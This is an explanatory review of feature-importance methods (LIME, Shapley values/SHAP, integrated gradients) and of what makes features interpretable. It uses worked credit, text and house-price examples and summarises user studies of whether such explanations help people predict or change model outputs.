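# Feature-importance explanations and interpretable features: when they help and when the features mislead

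## What does a feature-importance explanation say, and how is it computed?

A machine-learning model turns an input, such as a loan application or a paragraph of text, into an output, such as a probability of default or a label. Most models have too many parameters for anyone to follow this calculation by reading it. People can instead read a feature-importance explanation, which many papers call a feature attribution. It lists features of the input, with a number for how much each contributed to the output. A feature is one of the pieces someone has divided the input into, such as a column of a table, a word or a patch of an image. Lenders use these lists because American credit rules require them to give declined applicants specific reasons or tell them they have the right to ask for those reasons. Engineers use the lists to catch models that rely on accidental patterns in their training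 data.

### Two lists of scores

Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, follow one declined applicant from a simulated population. The applicant has an account at least 90 days past due and has drawn 53 percent of a $30,809 credit limit. The model works in log odds of default, the logarithm of the chance of default divided by the chance of repayment. Its estimate for this applicant stands 1.76 above the average for fifty applicants who narrowly passed, and the scores divide up that gap:

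| Feature | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Late payments | +1.87 |
| Age of the credit file | +0.40 |
| Revolving credit (balance, limit, share of the limit in use) | −0.07 |
| Installment debt | −0.13 |
| Public record | −0.13 |
| Credit seeking (recent inquiries and new accounts) | −0.18 |

A positive score means the feature raises the estimated risk of default. The score for late payments is larger than the whole gap because four other features lower the estimate. The +0.40 comes from an interaction that Sudjianto and Burakov built into the simulation, in which a short credit history lowers the risk of applicants who use much of their credit. This is why the score is positive even though the applicant's oldest account goes back 24 years.

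For text, the features are usually words. *Data Science Principles for Interpretable and Explainable AI* (Sankaran, 2024) gives the example of a hotel review that a model has classified as negative, where a reader wants to know which phrases mattered most. Suppose the review is "Spotless room, but the staff were rude" and the model gives a 0.90 probability that it is negative. With invented numbers, the list might be: "rude" +0.45, "spotless" −0.20, "but" +0.10, "staff" +0.04, "room" −0.02. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (Hwang, Bell and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual convention, which is to read importance from the size of the number and direction from its sign, and to sort by size regardless of sign.

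Both lists are local explanations, since each concerns a single prediction. A global explanation describes the model's behavior over many inputs. Counting local explanations can give a rough global one. In the credit simulation, for example, late payments top the list for 57 percent of the declined applicants, and revolving credit for 26 percent. A feature that rarely matters overall may still decide a particular application.

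### What would make a list good

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two standards that earlier papers often conflated. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model does. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. They imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this system because sensible-looking highlights would indicate a correct answer, even though the highlights would be unrelated to how the model reached its output. In court, a plausible but unfaithful explanation could do real damage, because a judge might mistake it for the model's reasoning behind a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

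People therefore can't check faithfulness by asking whether a list looks right, because if they already knew how the model worked, they would not need the list. One common test is to delete the highest-scoring features and see whether the output changes. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness comes in degrees, since any explanation shorter than the model leaves something out, and that every method would fail if a single counterexample were enough to reject it.

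A third standard is simulatability, or how well a person can predict a model's outputs on new inputs. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, proposed the basic experiment, in which people see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. Hase and Bansal (2020) point out in *Evaluating Explainable AI* that many explanations reveal the output, so a person can pass without understanding the model. One remedy is to ask about an altered input that the explanation did not cover.

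### Taking one feature away

The most direct way to score a feature's importance is to remove the feature and measure how much the model's output changes. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) found in *Explaining by Removing* that 26 published methods, including the most widely used ones, are variations on this idea.

To illustrate the methods below, suppose a model scores loan applications on two features, income and age. Its output is 0.2 when it has neither, 0.5 with income only, 0.3 with age only and 0.8 with both. (It is hard to define what it means for a model to "have" only one of its inputs, and this problem is discussed below.) Removing income from the full application lowers the output from 0.8 to 0.3, so income gets an importance score of 0.5. Removing age lowers it from 0.8 to 0.5, so age gets 0.3.

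These scores sum to 0.8, but the two features together moved the output by only 0.6. The method counts 0.2 of the output twice because that part appears only when both features are present, so removing either one removes it. When features overlap, the method undercounts instead. If two columns record the same missed payment, dropping either one loses no information, so both score zero even though the missed payment matters a great deal.

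### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which removes many combinations of features and fits a simple model to the resulting predictions. LIME starts with an interpretable representation, the set of human-readable features that the explanation will use. A text classifier may work on embeddings, long lists of numbers that represent words but that a reader couldn't interpret. LIME instead describes the text as a list with a 1 for each word that is present and a 0 for each word that has been removed, so the original text is all ones.

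The method then makes altered copies of the input by switching random selections of ones to zeros, turns each copy back into real text with those words missing, and runs the original model on it. Copies closer to the original get more weight. Finally LIME fits a linear model g, a weighted sum of the ones and zeros, by making this total as small as possible:

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here f(z) is the original model's output on an altered copy z, z′ is the same copy written as ones and zeros, and π(z) is the copy's proximity weight. The weights in g are the importance scores, and a cap on how many words can have nonzero weights in g keeps the list short.

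In the loan example there are only four possible copies. If the full application gets a weight of 1, the two copies with one feature missing get 0.5 each, and the empty one gets 0.2, the best linear fit is 0.10, plus 0.44 if income is present and 0.24 if age is present. This gives 0.78 for the full application, while the model gives 0.8. The two differ because a linear formula cannot reproduce the part of the output that depends on both features together. The proximity weights determine how this error is spread across the copies, so other weights would have given other scores.

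Even an approximate list can be very useful. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94 percent accuracy on posts held back from training. For one post, LIME gave high scores to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have no bearing on religion. "Posting" occurred in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent of those belonged to the atheism class. Anyone reading the list could see that the classifier was relying on irrelevant words, which was not apparent from its accuracy.

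The original paper describes two cases where the method fails. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", no list of image patches can explain the label, because the sepia tone covers the whole image. And if the model is highly nonlinear even close to the input, no linear fit will be faithful.

### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values deal with the double counting. They come from cooperative game theory, the study of how groups divide what they produce together. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) explains them with the example of a company whose profit depends on which employees turn up. The share an employee deserves, their Shapley value, is the rise in profit when they arrive, averaged over every possible order in which the staff could arrive one at a time.

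The loan model's two features, income and age, can be added in two orders. Income raises the output from 0.2 to 0.5 if it comes first, a gain of 0.3, and from 0.3 to 0.8 if it comes second, a gain of 0.5, so its average gain is 0.4. Age gains 0.1 when it comes first and 0.3 when it comes second, which averages to 0.2. Averaging splits the shared 0.2 gain evenly between the features, so their values sum to 0.6, the full change from 0.2 to 0.8.

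In general, for n features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The term v(S) is the output when only the features in S are present, so the second bracket is the gain from adding i. The first bracket is the fraction of all orderings of the features in which exactly the members of S come before i, which is always one half when there are two features.

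Several methods already used Shapley values to explain models when *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposed SHAP as a common measure that those methods and others, such as LIME, approximate. The name now covers a family of ways to estimate the values. A SHAP explanation starts from a base value, the model's expected output when no features are known, and adds a score for each feature to reach the actual output. Lundberg and Lee proved that, among explanations that add up one score per feature, only Shapley values satisfy three conditions together. The base value and the scores must sum to the model's output. A feature absent from the input must score zero. If a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its score must not fall.

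They also showed that LIME's regression yields Shapley values if its proximity weights follow a particular formula. That formula gives infinite weight to the full input and the empty one, so the fit must match the model's output exactly on both. In the loan example, those outputs are 0.8 and 0.2, and the scores change from 0.44 and 0.24 to 0.4 and 0.2.

Exact calculation takes too much computation when there are many features. Six features have only 64 combinations, so Sudjianto and Burakov could calculate the credit scores above exactly, once for each of the fifty comparison applicants. Twenty features have more than a million combinations, and a page of text has hundreds of words, each of which can be a feature. Most software therefore samples combinations or uses the structure of a particular type of model.

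### Integrated gradients

Importance scores for neural networks can take less computation, because software can compute the network's gradient, the rate at which the output changes as each input number changes. But the gradient at the input is a poor importance score. For example, if a function rises steadily until its input reaches 1 and stays flat afterward, its gradient at an input of 2 is zero, even though raising the input from 0 to 2 increased the output.

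Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, avoid this by choosing a baseline, a reference input that stands for the absence of the features. Their method, integrated gradients, moves in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the actual input x and adds up the gradients on the way:

IG(i) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The scores sum to the model's output on the input minus its output on the baseline. In practice, 20 to 300 steps along the line from the baseline to the input usually bring the sum within 5 percent of that difference.

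Integrated gradients and Shapley values can disagree even on a simple function. Suppose the output is the smaller of two numbers, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). Integrated gradients give all the credit to the first number, because it is the smaller one at every point on the straight line from the baseline to the input. Shapley values give each number half the credit, because neither can raise the output without the other. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective". They also argued that integrated gradients are the only method in their class that meets certain conditions. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they supply new sets of conditions under which uniqueness holds.

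### What counts as a feature, and what counts as its absence

Someone has to make two choices before any of these calculations can start, and no theorem determines them. The formula for Shapley values divides credit among features but doesn't specify what the features should be.

In the credit example, Sudjianto and Burakov treated balance, limit and share of the limit in use as one feature. The share is the balance divided by the limit, so changing only one of the three would describe an applicant who cannot exist. But with this grouping, an applicant cannot tell from a high score for "revolving credit" whether the trouble is a large balance or a low limit. Grouping ages into ranges can also change how important age appears, and using single words as features misses effects that depend on word combinations. Sokol and Flach (2020) write in *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations*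 that an interpretable representation "defines the question that the explanation answers".

Removing part of an image is harder than deleting a word from a review. An image classifier needs a value for every pixel, so the software paints over the patch instead. Sokol and Flach covered all but one patch of a photograph that a model had labeled "Eskimo dog" with a probability of 83 percent. When they filled each covered patch with its own average color, the probability fell only to 77 percent, because the outlines of the dog still showed. When they used black, it fell to 9 percent. Importance scores computed with the average colors would therefore show how the model responds to losing very little information.

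In a table, zero often doesn't mean "nothing", so using it as a baseline can make a feature's score depend on how the feature is coded. Chen and colleagues explain one prediction for a man, from a linear model of height, weight and gender, with zero as the baseline. Gender scores 0 if the table codes men as 0, but −10 if it codes men as 1 and the model's coefficients change to match, even though the two models give identical outputs for everyone. Using averages as the baseline avoids this problem, but the average of a gender column represents a person who is half male and half female.

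Many methods therefore try a range of values for the missing features and average the outputs. They can draw these values from the data at random, which gives marginal Shapley values, or only from cases that match the features still present, which gives conditional Shapley values. Random draws can produce combinations that never occur. Matched draws keep the combinations realistic, but they can give one feature credit for another's effect. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, fitted a linear model to diabetes data. Seven of the ten features had no effect on the model's output, but the conditional version still gave them nonzero scores. They conclude that the uniqueness result means little in practice, since many different calculations can be called Shapley values. Researchers have not settled on one version. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values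 Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as standard, while Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP that way but suggested random draws as an approximation because conditional values are hard to estimate.

Late payments were the main reason for declining the applicant above when the comparison group was a broad sample of people who narrowly passed. Sudjianto and Burakov also compared the applicant with fifty people who narrowly passed and whose records the model treats as most similar. All fifty had late payments too, and they used on average only 27 percent of their credit limits. The score for late payments fell from 1.87 to 0.61, while the score for revolving credit rose from −0.07 to 1.14, making it the main reason. Sudjianto and Burakov chose this case because the switch was unusually large, but changing the comparison group changed the top reason for 32 percent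 of declined applicants. Replacing the fitted model with the true risk formula behind the simulation changed it for only about 7 percent. In this simulation, at least, the choice of comparison group mattered more than the model's errors.

### Three questions the scores might answer

A reader may take a score such as "income 0.4" as a fact about the model or about lending. In a 2021 review of 70 papers on interpretability, Hase and Shen distinguish three things that importance scores might describe. The first is how one trained model behaves, with its parameters fixed. The second is how models behave when people train them in a certain way on certain data, since a second training run could produce a model that relies on other features. The third is the task itself, meaning which information anyone would need to solve it.

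The choice between random and matched draws depends partly on which of these one wants to know. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, compare two cases. In the first, a bank declines an applicant, who wants to know what would change this bank's decision. They trained a model on loan data, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and reset the top features one by one to their average values. The predicted risk fell much faster with rankings from random draws than with rankings from matched draws, because matched draws also give credit to features that the model does not use. Arithmetic nearly guarantees this result, since in a linear model the score from random draws is exactly the change that such a reset produces. The result still shows that an applicant who follows the matched-draw ranking may work on features that have no effect on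 the bank's decision.

Their second case concerns biologists who want to know which genes affect the response to a cancer drug and do not care about any particular model. The researchers simulated a drug response that depended on 40 out of 1,000 genes, then fitted a model that tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Matched draws found more of the 40 genes because they spread credit to genes the model had dropped, the same property that misleads the loan applicant.

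To answer the question about training, some methods leave a feature out, train a new model without it and compare the two models. Their scores measure how well a model can be trained on the remaining features. If two features carry the same information, retraining without one of them may not hurt performance, even if the model already in use depends on it heavily. Hase and Shen found that researchers rarely state which of these questions their feature-importance methods are meant to answer, so it is hard to find more than a couple of methods that anyone has compared on the same question.

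## What makes a feature interpretable, and to whom?

LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients all report a score beside each feature's name, so even a perfectly faithful score is useless to someone who doesn't know what the name refers to. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) applies the same condition to models themselves. One kind of transparency it describes is decomposability, which requires an intuitive explanation for every input, parameter and calculation. A decision tree that splits on whether a patient's diastolic blood pressure is over 150 can meet this requirement, but a model with anonymous or heavily engineered inputs does not, however simple its arithmetic.

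Linear models are commonly considered more interpretable than neural networks, but this depends partly on the features they use. Lipton points out that a linear model often needs heavily engineered features to perform as well as a neural network, which can work from nearly raw data. Someone choosing between the two may have to give up either a calculation they can follow or inputs they can recognize.

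The MIT course notes *Interpretability in Data-Centric ML* illustrate the problem using data on California house prices. Each row describes a block of houses, and a decision tree predicts the block's median price through yes-or-no questions. Decision trees are among the easiest models to follow, but the questions in this one are about principal components, which are weighted sums of the original columns, chosen to keep as much of the variation in the data as possible. With invented numbers, a question might be whether 0.6 × income − 0.3 × rooms + 0.5 × latitude is above 1.2. A reader can answer each question and follow the branches without learning anything about house prices.

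The notes also show importance scores for two other models of the same data, one with automatically engineered features and one with the original columns. Both models account for about 85 percent of the variation in prices, so the engineered features added almost no accuracy, and they made the explanation much harder to read.

### Five projects with real users

In *The Need for Interpretable Features*, Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022) argue that models are "only as interpretable as their features". They base this on five projects in which they built models or explanation tools for people who mostly had no training in machine learning.

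In one study, social workers had to decide which reports of possible child abuse to investigate. A linear regression model gave each report a risk score from 1 to 20, using more than 400 features that people had made by hand and described in ordinary English. By most definitions, both the model and its features were interpretable. Yet when the researchers showed the social workers how much each feature had contributed to a score, most of the confusion and distrust came from the features rather than from the model or the type of explanation. Some features were confusingly worded, such as "role of child is sibling is FALSE". Others were clear but seemed irrelevant, such as whether the family received food aid.

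Security analysts found raw logs more useful than their model's features. The model looked for malware that generates many internet domain names and tries them one by one until it reaches one the attacker has registered. Its features summarized each machine's traffic, for example as the number of failed lookups or the randomness of the names, but the analysts had to investigate the actual names to decide whether an attack was real. The designers then had to work out which lines of the log to show.

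Six clinicians, with an average of 17.5 years' experience, reviewed SHAP scores for a model that predicted complications after heart surgery. They found the mean of a patient's heart rate less useful than the original signal. Zewe (2022), in *Building explainability into the components of machine-learning models*, reports that they wanted to look for anomalies in the signal. By contrast, researchers who worked on online courses preferred a single feature called "participation" to separate features such as the number of forum posts.

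In the fifth project, six experts reviewed anomalies that a model had found in satellite sensor readings. They were confused when the display did not distinguish real readings from values that software had added to fill gaps.

### Ten properties of features

Zytek and colleagues turned these lessons into a list of ten properties. They illustrate them with a model that predicts a car's top speed:

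| Property | What it requires | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predictive | It correlates with the outcome | Horsepower |
| Model-compatible | The model can take it in without an error | "Color is blue" as true or false, but not color as a word |
| Model-ready | It has the form that developers used in training | Horsepower after rescaling |
| Readable | Its name uses words or codes that users know | "Horsepower", but not "x12" |
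| Human-worded | Its description is the most natural one for users | "Color: blue", but not "Color is blue: TRUE" |
| Understandable | It refers to something in the real world that users can reason about | Horsepower, but not rescaled horsepower |
| Meaningful | Users have reason to believe it is related to the outcome | Horsepower, but not color |
| Abstract concept | It combines several measurements into one familiar idea | "Quality" |
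| Trackable | Users can trace it to the raw data behind it | "Yearly miles traveled", but not "quality" |
| Simulatable | Users could recompute it from the raw data | "Total miles traveled per year", but not "yearly miles traveled", which might be an average or a trend |

Whether a feature is simulatable in this sense is a separate matter from the simulatability of a model's predictions.

Which properties matter depends on what the reader wants to do. Developers build and test models, and theorists study how models work, so both usually want features in the form the model uses. Decision makers, such as the child welfare screeners, act on predictions in their own field and are more likely to need features that are readable, human-worded and understandable. The same is true of the people a decision affects, who may want to contest it and often know neither machine learning nor the field. Ethicists,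 who examine a model's fairness, may need either kind of feature. Any of these groups may want features that are meaningful or trackable. None of the five projects studied affected people, so no field evidence supports the advice for someone like a declined loan applicant.

Some of these properties conflict. A composite such as "quality" is quick to read, but it hides the measurements behind it. Restricting a model to features that users find meaningful would prevent it from discovering real patterns that nobody expected. Child welfare screeners trusted their existing way of deciding and mainly wanted the model to point out what they had missed, so it mattered that they found its features meaningful. Zytek and colleagues suggest that people who hope to learn something new about their field might care less about whether features are meaningful and be content with ones they can understand.

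Other researchers have rarely been this specific. Zytek and colleagues searched 19 leading conferences and journals for machine-learning papers published since 2015 that used the phrase "interpretable features" or an equivalent, and found 106. Of these, 47 used the phrase without elaborating, and only 30 offered any definition or measure. Seven defined interpretable features as those that humans had chosen or made, or features similar to those, a definition that the confusing child welfare features would have met. Only one paper had measured interpretability with users, by asking 35 people to calculate a feature's value on new data from its formula. A phrase search will miss papers that study the same problem under another name, so these counts are better evidence that researchers use the term loosely than that they know little about the problem.

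In *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2025) developed a questionnaire to measure how understandable individual features are. They asked 1,440 people to rate statements about features used in hiring, medicine and lending, such as credit score and tumor stage. The answers fell into two groups, one about whether people knew what a feature measured and how, and the other about whether it seemed a sensible basis for the prediction. The two were correlated, at about 0.5 for numerical features and 0.7 for categorical ones, but a single overall score fitted the data much worse. This supports treating "understandable" and "meaningful" as separate properties.

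The questionnaire measures the second of these only roughly, because its statements are about whether a feature is important, whether it should be used and whether its influence is fair. Someone who knows why postcodes predict loan defaults, but considers their use unfair, would give a low rating. The questionnaire also records how well people think they understand a feature, which may differ from how well they actually understand it.

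### Translating scores into readable features

A developer can sometimes leave the model unchanged and translate its explanation into a form the reader understands. Zytek et al. (2023) built Pyreal, a Python library, for this purpose. It distinguishes the data's original form, the form the model needs, the form the explanation method needs, and an interpretable form for the reader. After computing the importance scores, Pyreal converts them and the feature values into the interpretable form.

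How much this loses depends on the conversion. Standardization, for example, subtracts a column's average and divides by its standard deviation. If incomes average $40,000 with a standard deviation of $15,000, an income of $50,000 becomes 0.67. Each income corresponds to exactly one standardized value, so Pyreal can show $50,000 again and leave the Shapley value as it was. Nothing is lost. (Weights in a linear model do need converting. A weight of 0.3 per standard deviation becomes 0.3 / 15,000, or 0.00002, per dollar.)

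Categories take more work to explain because many models cannot use a word such as "inland" as input. Developers often use one-hot encoding, which gives each category its own column, with a 1 if it applies and a 0 if it doesn't. An explanation might then list "inland: 1" with a score of −0.30, "near bay: 0" with −0.06 and "near ocean: 0" with −0.04. Pyreal combines these columns into one feature, "ocean proximity: inland", and adds their scores to get −0.40, so the total for the whole explanation stays the same.

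If the model adds up a separate contribution from each column, −0.40 is also the Shapley value that ocean proximity would have received as a single feature. If the model includes interactions, the two values may differ. For example, if an effect appears only when two of the columns and a house's age are all present, Shapley values give each of the three a third of the credit. The two columns together get two-thirds, but they would get half as a single feature.

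Flagging a filled-in value changes no scores. It restores a fact that the model-ready column has lost, namely that nobody measured this number.

Aggregation is harder to undo. If a model receives only the mean of a patient's heart rate, the importance score applies to that mean, which very different recordings can share. A display can show the original signal next to the score, but it cannot show which moments affected the prediction.

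Making features coarser for readers loses information too. In their 2022 taxonomy, Zytek and colleagues use forest data in which patches at 3,179 and 3,123 meters both become "subalpine". A model that uses exact elevation may treat the two patches differently, and a reader would then see the same label with two different scores. Combining features can also hide what a model relies on, since scores of +0.5 and −0.5 sum to zero. They also warn that a developer could conceal the effect of race on a prediction of reoffending by including it in a feature called "socioeconomic factors".

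A later addition to Pyreal, described in *Explingo* (Zytek, Pido and colleagues, 2024), uses the language model GPT-4o to turn the list of scores into prose. Given a living area of 2,090 square feet with a score of 16,382, the model might write that the living space raises the predicted price by about $16,400. GPT-4o also graded the results on scales from 0 to 4. With no sample text to imitate, the basic prompt averaged 4.0 for accuracy and 2.5 for style. One handwritten sample raised style to 3.6 but lowered accuracy to 3.3. Adding three generated samples that had already scored well brought accuracy back to 3.8.

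Some of the low accuracy grades were probably grading errors. The grader seems to have rejected phrases such as "the larger file size" because it had no information about typical file sizes. No readers evaluated the text. Prose can also change the meaning of an explanation. One handwritten sample describes a house as "cheaper because" it has less living space, although a SHAP score explains only the model's predicted price.

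### Are models only as interpretable as their features?

The claim is close to true by definition for an explanation that lists a model's own inputs. Whether features are usually the main obstacle is an empirical question, and the evidence is limited. It comes mainly from one research group's projects, which used tables and time series and involved users who were mostly experts in their own fields. The child welfare studies identified what confused the screeners, but the taxonomy paper reports no comparison with screeners who received better features. The security case can also be interpreted differently, because analysts needed the logs to investigate an attack, and logs can help with that without explaining why the model raised an alert.

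In *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) tested the idea more directly by changing the features the model used. One dataset concerned customers leaving a phone company, and the other concerned medical measurements that can reveal whether someone smokes. For each, they identified the eight or nine most informative features, trained a model on the five that a panel had rated most understandable, and compared it with a model trained on the five most informative. In the smoking data, selecting for understandability replaced serum creatinine and GTP, a liver enzyme, with age and weight. Because the model used the readable features directly, its explanations did not have to be translated into more readable terms.

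The results depended on how the researchers asked the question. When 59 people rated explanations one at a time, on a scale from 10 to 50, those with understandable features scored 1.0 point higher for the phone data and 0.1 higher for the medical data. Either difference could be due to chance. Another 60 people saw two explanations side by side and chose the one they understood better. They chose the one with understandable features 62 percent of the time for the phone data and 67 percent for the medical data, more often than chance would explain. The two results are compatible because a direct comparison is more sensitive to small differences. But people may choose familiar words without understanding the prediction any better, and the study did not test comprehension.

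Plain words are not enough to make a feature interpretable. The panel gave "Hearing (right)" a fairly low score, which the researchers think may be due to its units of measurement.

Choosing understandable features barely reduced accuracy. Balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates for the two possible outcomes, differed by less than 0.2 percentage points between the models. In the child welfare project, too, Zytek told Zewe that performance dropped by an "almost negligible" amount when the model was retrained on interpretable features alone. The number of features may affect accuracy more. In the smoking data, a model with all 24 features reached a balanced accuracy of 83 percent, against about 75 percent for either model with five.

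Readers can misinterpret the scores even when they understand every feature. In Lipton's example, a linear model predicts flu risk, and its weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency. A reader could therefore draw the wrong conclusion about vaccines from that weight.

The claim is harder to apply to text and images, which Zytek and colleagues deliberately left out of their taxonomy. LIME can explain a text classifier in words even when the classifier's inputs are embeddings that people can't read.

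## Do importance scores help people more when the features are interpretable?

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal found that LIME helped people predict the output of a model trained on census records but not one trained on movie reviews. The words in a review are at least as easy to understand as the columns of a census table, so this result doesn't show that importance scores help more when the features are interpretable. Later experiments suggest that other things matter more, such as whether what people learn from one input applies to the next.

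### Predicting models of tables and text

Hase and Bansal collected 2,166 predictions from 32 trained undergraduates, who had all taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Some students predicted the output of a neural network that used census records to classify whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Others predicted the output of a network that labeled single sentences from movie reviews as positive or negative. LIME's explanations listed five features with their weights.

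Students took two kinds of test. In the first, they studied 16 examples along with the network's outputs, then predicted its output for new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and repeated their predictions. They never saw explanations of the inputs they were tested on, so no explanation could give away the network's output. The network was wrong on half of the inputs, so students could not do well by working out the true answer and assuming that the network agreed. In the second test, students saw an input and the network's output, and predicted its output for an altered version of the input. They did this once without explanations and once with an explanation of the original input.

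Before seeing explanations, students correctly predicted the network's output 71 percent of the time for census records and 63 percent for reviews. LIME explanations raised their accuracy by 11.25 points on the records (p = .014) and by 0.99 points on the reviews (p = .834). The p-value is the probability of a change at least this large if explanations had no effect.

This is weaker evidence for a difference between tables and text than it may seem. Hase and Bansal tried five explanation methods on each kind of data, and only LIME on census records had a p-value below .05, at .014. If no method worked, ten independent tests would still produce at least one p-value that low about 13 percent of the time. The estimates are also imprecise, with margins of error of about 9 points for the records and 10 for the reviews. LIME's two results differ by about 10 points, with a margin of error of roughly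 13. Hase and Bansal advise caution because of the wide margins.

Even if the difference is real, the two tasks used different networks, and the students started from different levels of accuracy. Features also recur more often in the census task, where every record has the same dozen or so columns, than in the reviews, which draw on a vocabulary of thousands of words. Students who learn that the network gives weight to education can use this for the next person, but they may never see a word like "bittersweet" again. This would make table features more useful for prediction even if people understood both kinds equally well.

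One of the failures shows that readable features are not enough if the scores don't show what the network depends on. The network rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, but rated the altered sentence "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events" as negative. LIME's explanation of the original started from a baseline of 0.91 and gave each of the five words it listed a weight below 0.04, so it did not suggest that changing three of them would reverse the label. The students knew what "bittersweet" meant, but across all the explanation methods, only 7 of 13 predictions about this sentence were correct.

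Students also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed the reasons for an output. The ratings did not reliably predict who would do well. For reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. Ratings may depend heavily on the person giving them. In the study by Rossberg and colleagues that compared understandable features with merely informative ones, differences between raters accounted for 55 percent of the remaining variation in scores for the phone data and 80 percent for the medical data. This is one reason to test what people can do with an explanation instead of asking whether they like it.

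### Changing a model's output

In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) gave people a better chance to learn from explanations of text. They used 1,600 hotel reviews that Ott and colleagues introduced in 2011. Half are genuine, and half are fakes that people were paid to write. Human readers can tell them apart only about 60 percent of the time, so participants had few preconceptions about which words a model would use. Researchers have also used these reviews to study words such as "Chicago", which everyone understands but few would connect with fakery. Arora and colleagues trained a linear model with one weight per word, which was right 87.8 percent of the time, and BERT, a language model from 2018, which was right 89.8 percent of the time.

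Each of the 173 participants worked through 20 practice reviews and 10 test reviews. For each review, they guessed the model's label, then had three minutes to edit the text so that the model became less confident in its label, without changing what the review said about the stay. For example, they could replace "My husband and I" with "We", but they couldn't invent an unfriendly receptionist. During practice, highlights showed how important each word was and updated as people typed, but the test reviews had no highlights. A test review followed every two practice reviews, because participants in Hase and Bansal's experiment had found it hard to remember what they had learned.

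No explanation made people significantly better at predicting either model. Even for the linear model, which many researchers would call interpretable, people who saw the true word weights during practice guessed 54.5 percent of labels correctly, against 53.1 percent for people who saw none. The results for editing were different, as the groups that worked with BERT show:

| Explanation during practice | Correct guesses of BERT's label | Average cut in BERT's confidence at test |
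| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 57.1% | 9.2 points |
| LIME | 56.4% | 6.1 points |
| Integrated gradients | 56.6% | 10.4 points |
| Word weights from a linear imitator | 60.5% | 14.9 points |
| The same weights and a list of 40 words | 55.7% | 23.6 points |

Arora and colleagues trained the imitator, a linear model, to reproduce BERT's labels on about 13,700 other hotel reviews, and it agreed with BERT on 88 percent of them. The list gave the 20 words the imitator associated most strongly with each label. Only the group with this list reduced BERT's confidence during the test by significantly more than the group without explanations. The group with the list also reversed BERT's label on 31.6 percent of test reviews, compared with 12.4 percent for the group without explanations.

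All of these groups saw ordinary words, so the readability of the features can't explain why one group did so much better. One advantage of the list over highlights was that its words applied to every review, whereas LIME and integrated gradients describe one review at a time. Another was that it suggested words to add, while highlights can only mark words already there. About 18 percent of the words or phrases people inserted during testing contained something from the list.

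People often followed the highlights. With LIME, 67 percent of the first words they replaced were among the top fifth of highlighted words. But replacing these words reduced BERT's confidence less than replacing words highlighted by integrated gradients or the imitator. Integrated gradients helped people during practice, when they could see the highlights, but not after the highlights were removed.

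Arora and colleagues argue that people could manipulate a model they couldn't predict because editing a review requires knowing only a few words that push the model one way. Predicting the label also requires judging how all the words in the review add up.

Both text experiments used models that are now old and small, and Hase and Bansal's network followed a design from 2016. The experiments are therefore better evidence about how people use scores attached to words than about how current language models behave.

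### How many features, and how people use them

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) varied the number of features while keeping them readable. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a linear model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, such as its size and its distance from the subway, and the same predicted price. The model used all eight features for some people and only square footage and the number of bathrooms for others. Only some people saw the weight of each feature.

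People who saw weights for two features were best at guessing what the model would predict. But in the first two experiments, people who saw all eight weights guessed worse than every other group, including those who saw no weights. Eight weights are probably too many to combine mentally, and trying to do so may have confused people. The problem can't be that they didn't understand the features, since everyone knows what a bedroom is.

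For a related task in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) showed 796 people explanations of two models that predicted Airbnb prices and asked which model would be more accurate on new listings. The number of features shown, which ranged from 1 to 19, had no detectable effect on people's choices. The researchers also gave one group a placebo that looked like the other explanations but contained random scores.

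Without the placebo group, which saw random importance scores, SHAP would have looked much more helpful than it was. On a table with 19 numeric features, people chose the better model 52.6 percent of the time with SHAP and 49.5 percent with random scores. The researchers then added eight more features, six of them one-hot columns. Accuracy rose to 69.5 percent with SHAP, but it also rose to 60.2 percent with random scores. Less readable columns are unlikely to have made random scores informative. Dinu and colleagues suspect that people without useful information chose the model with the smaller error on the listing they were shown, which was the right choice for five of the ten listings in the first table and six of the ten in the second.

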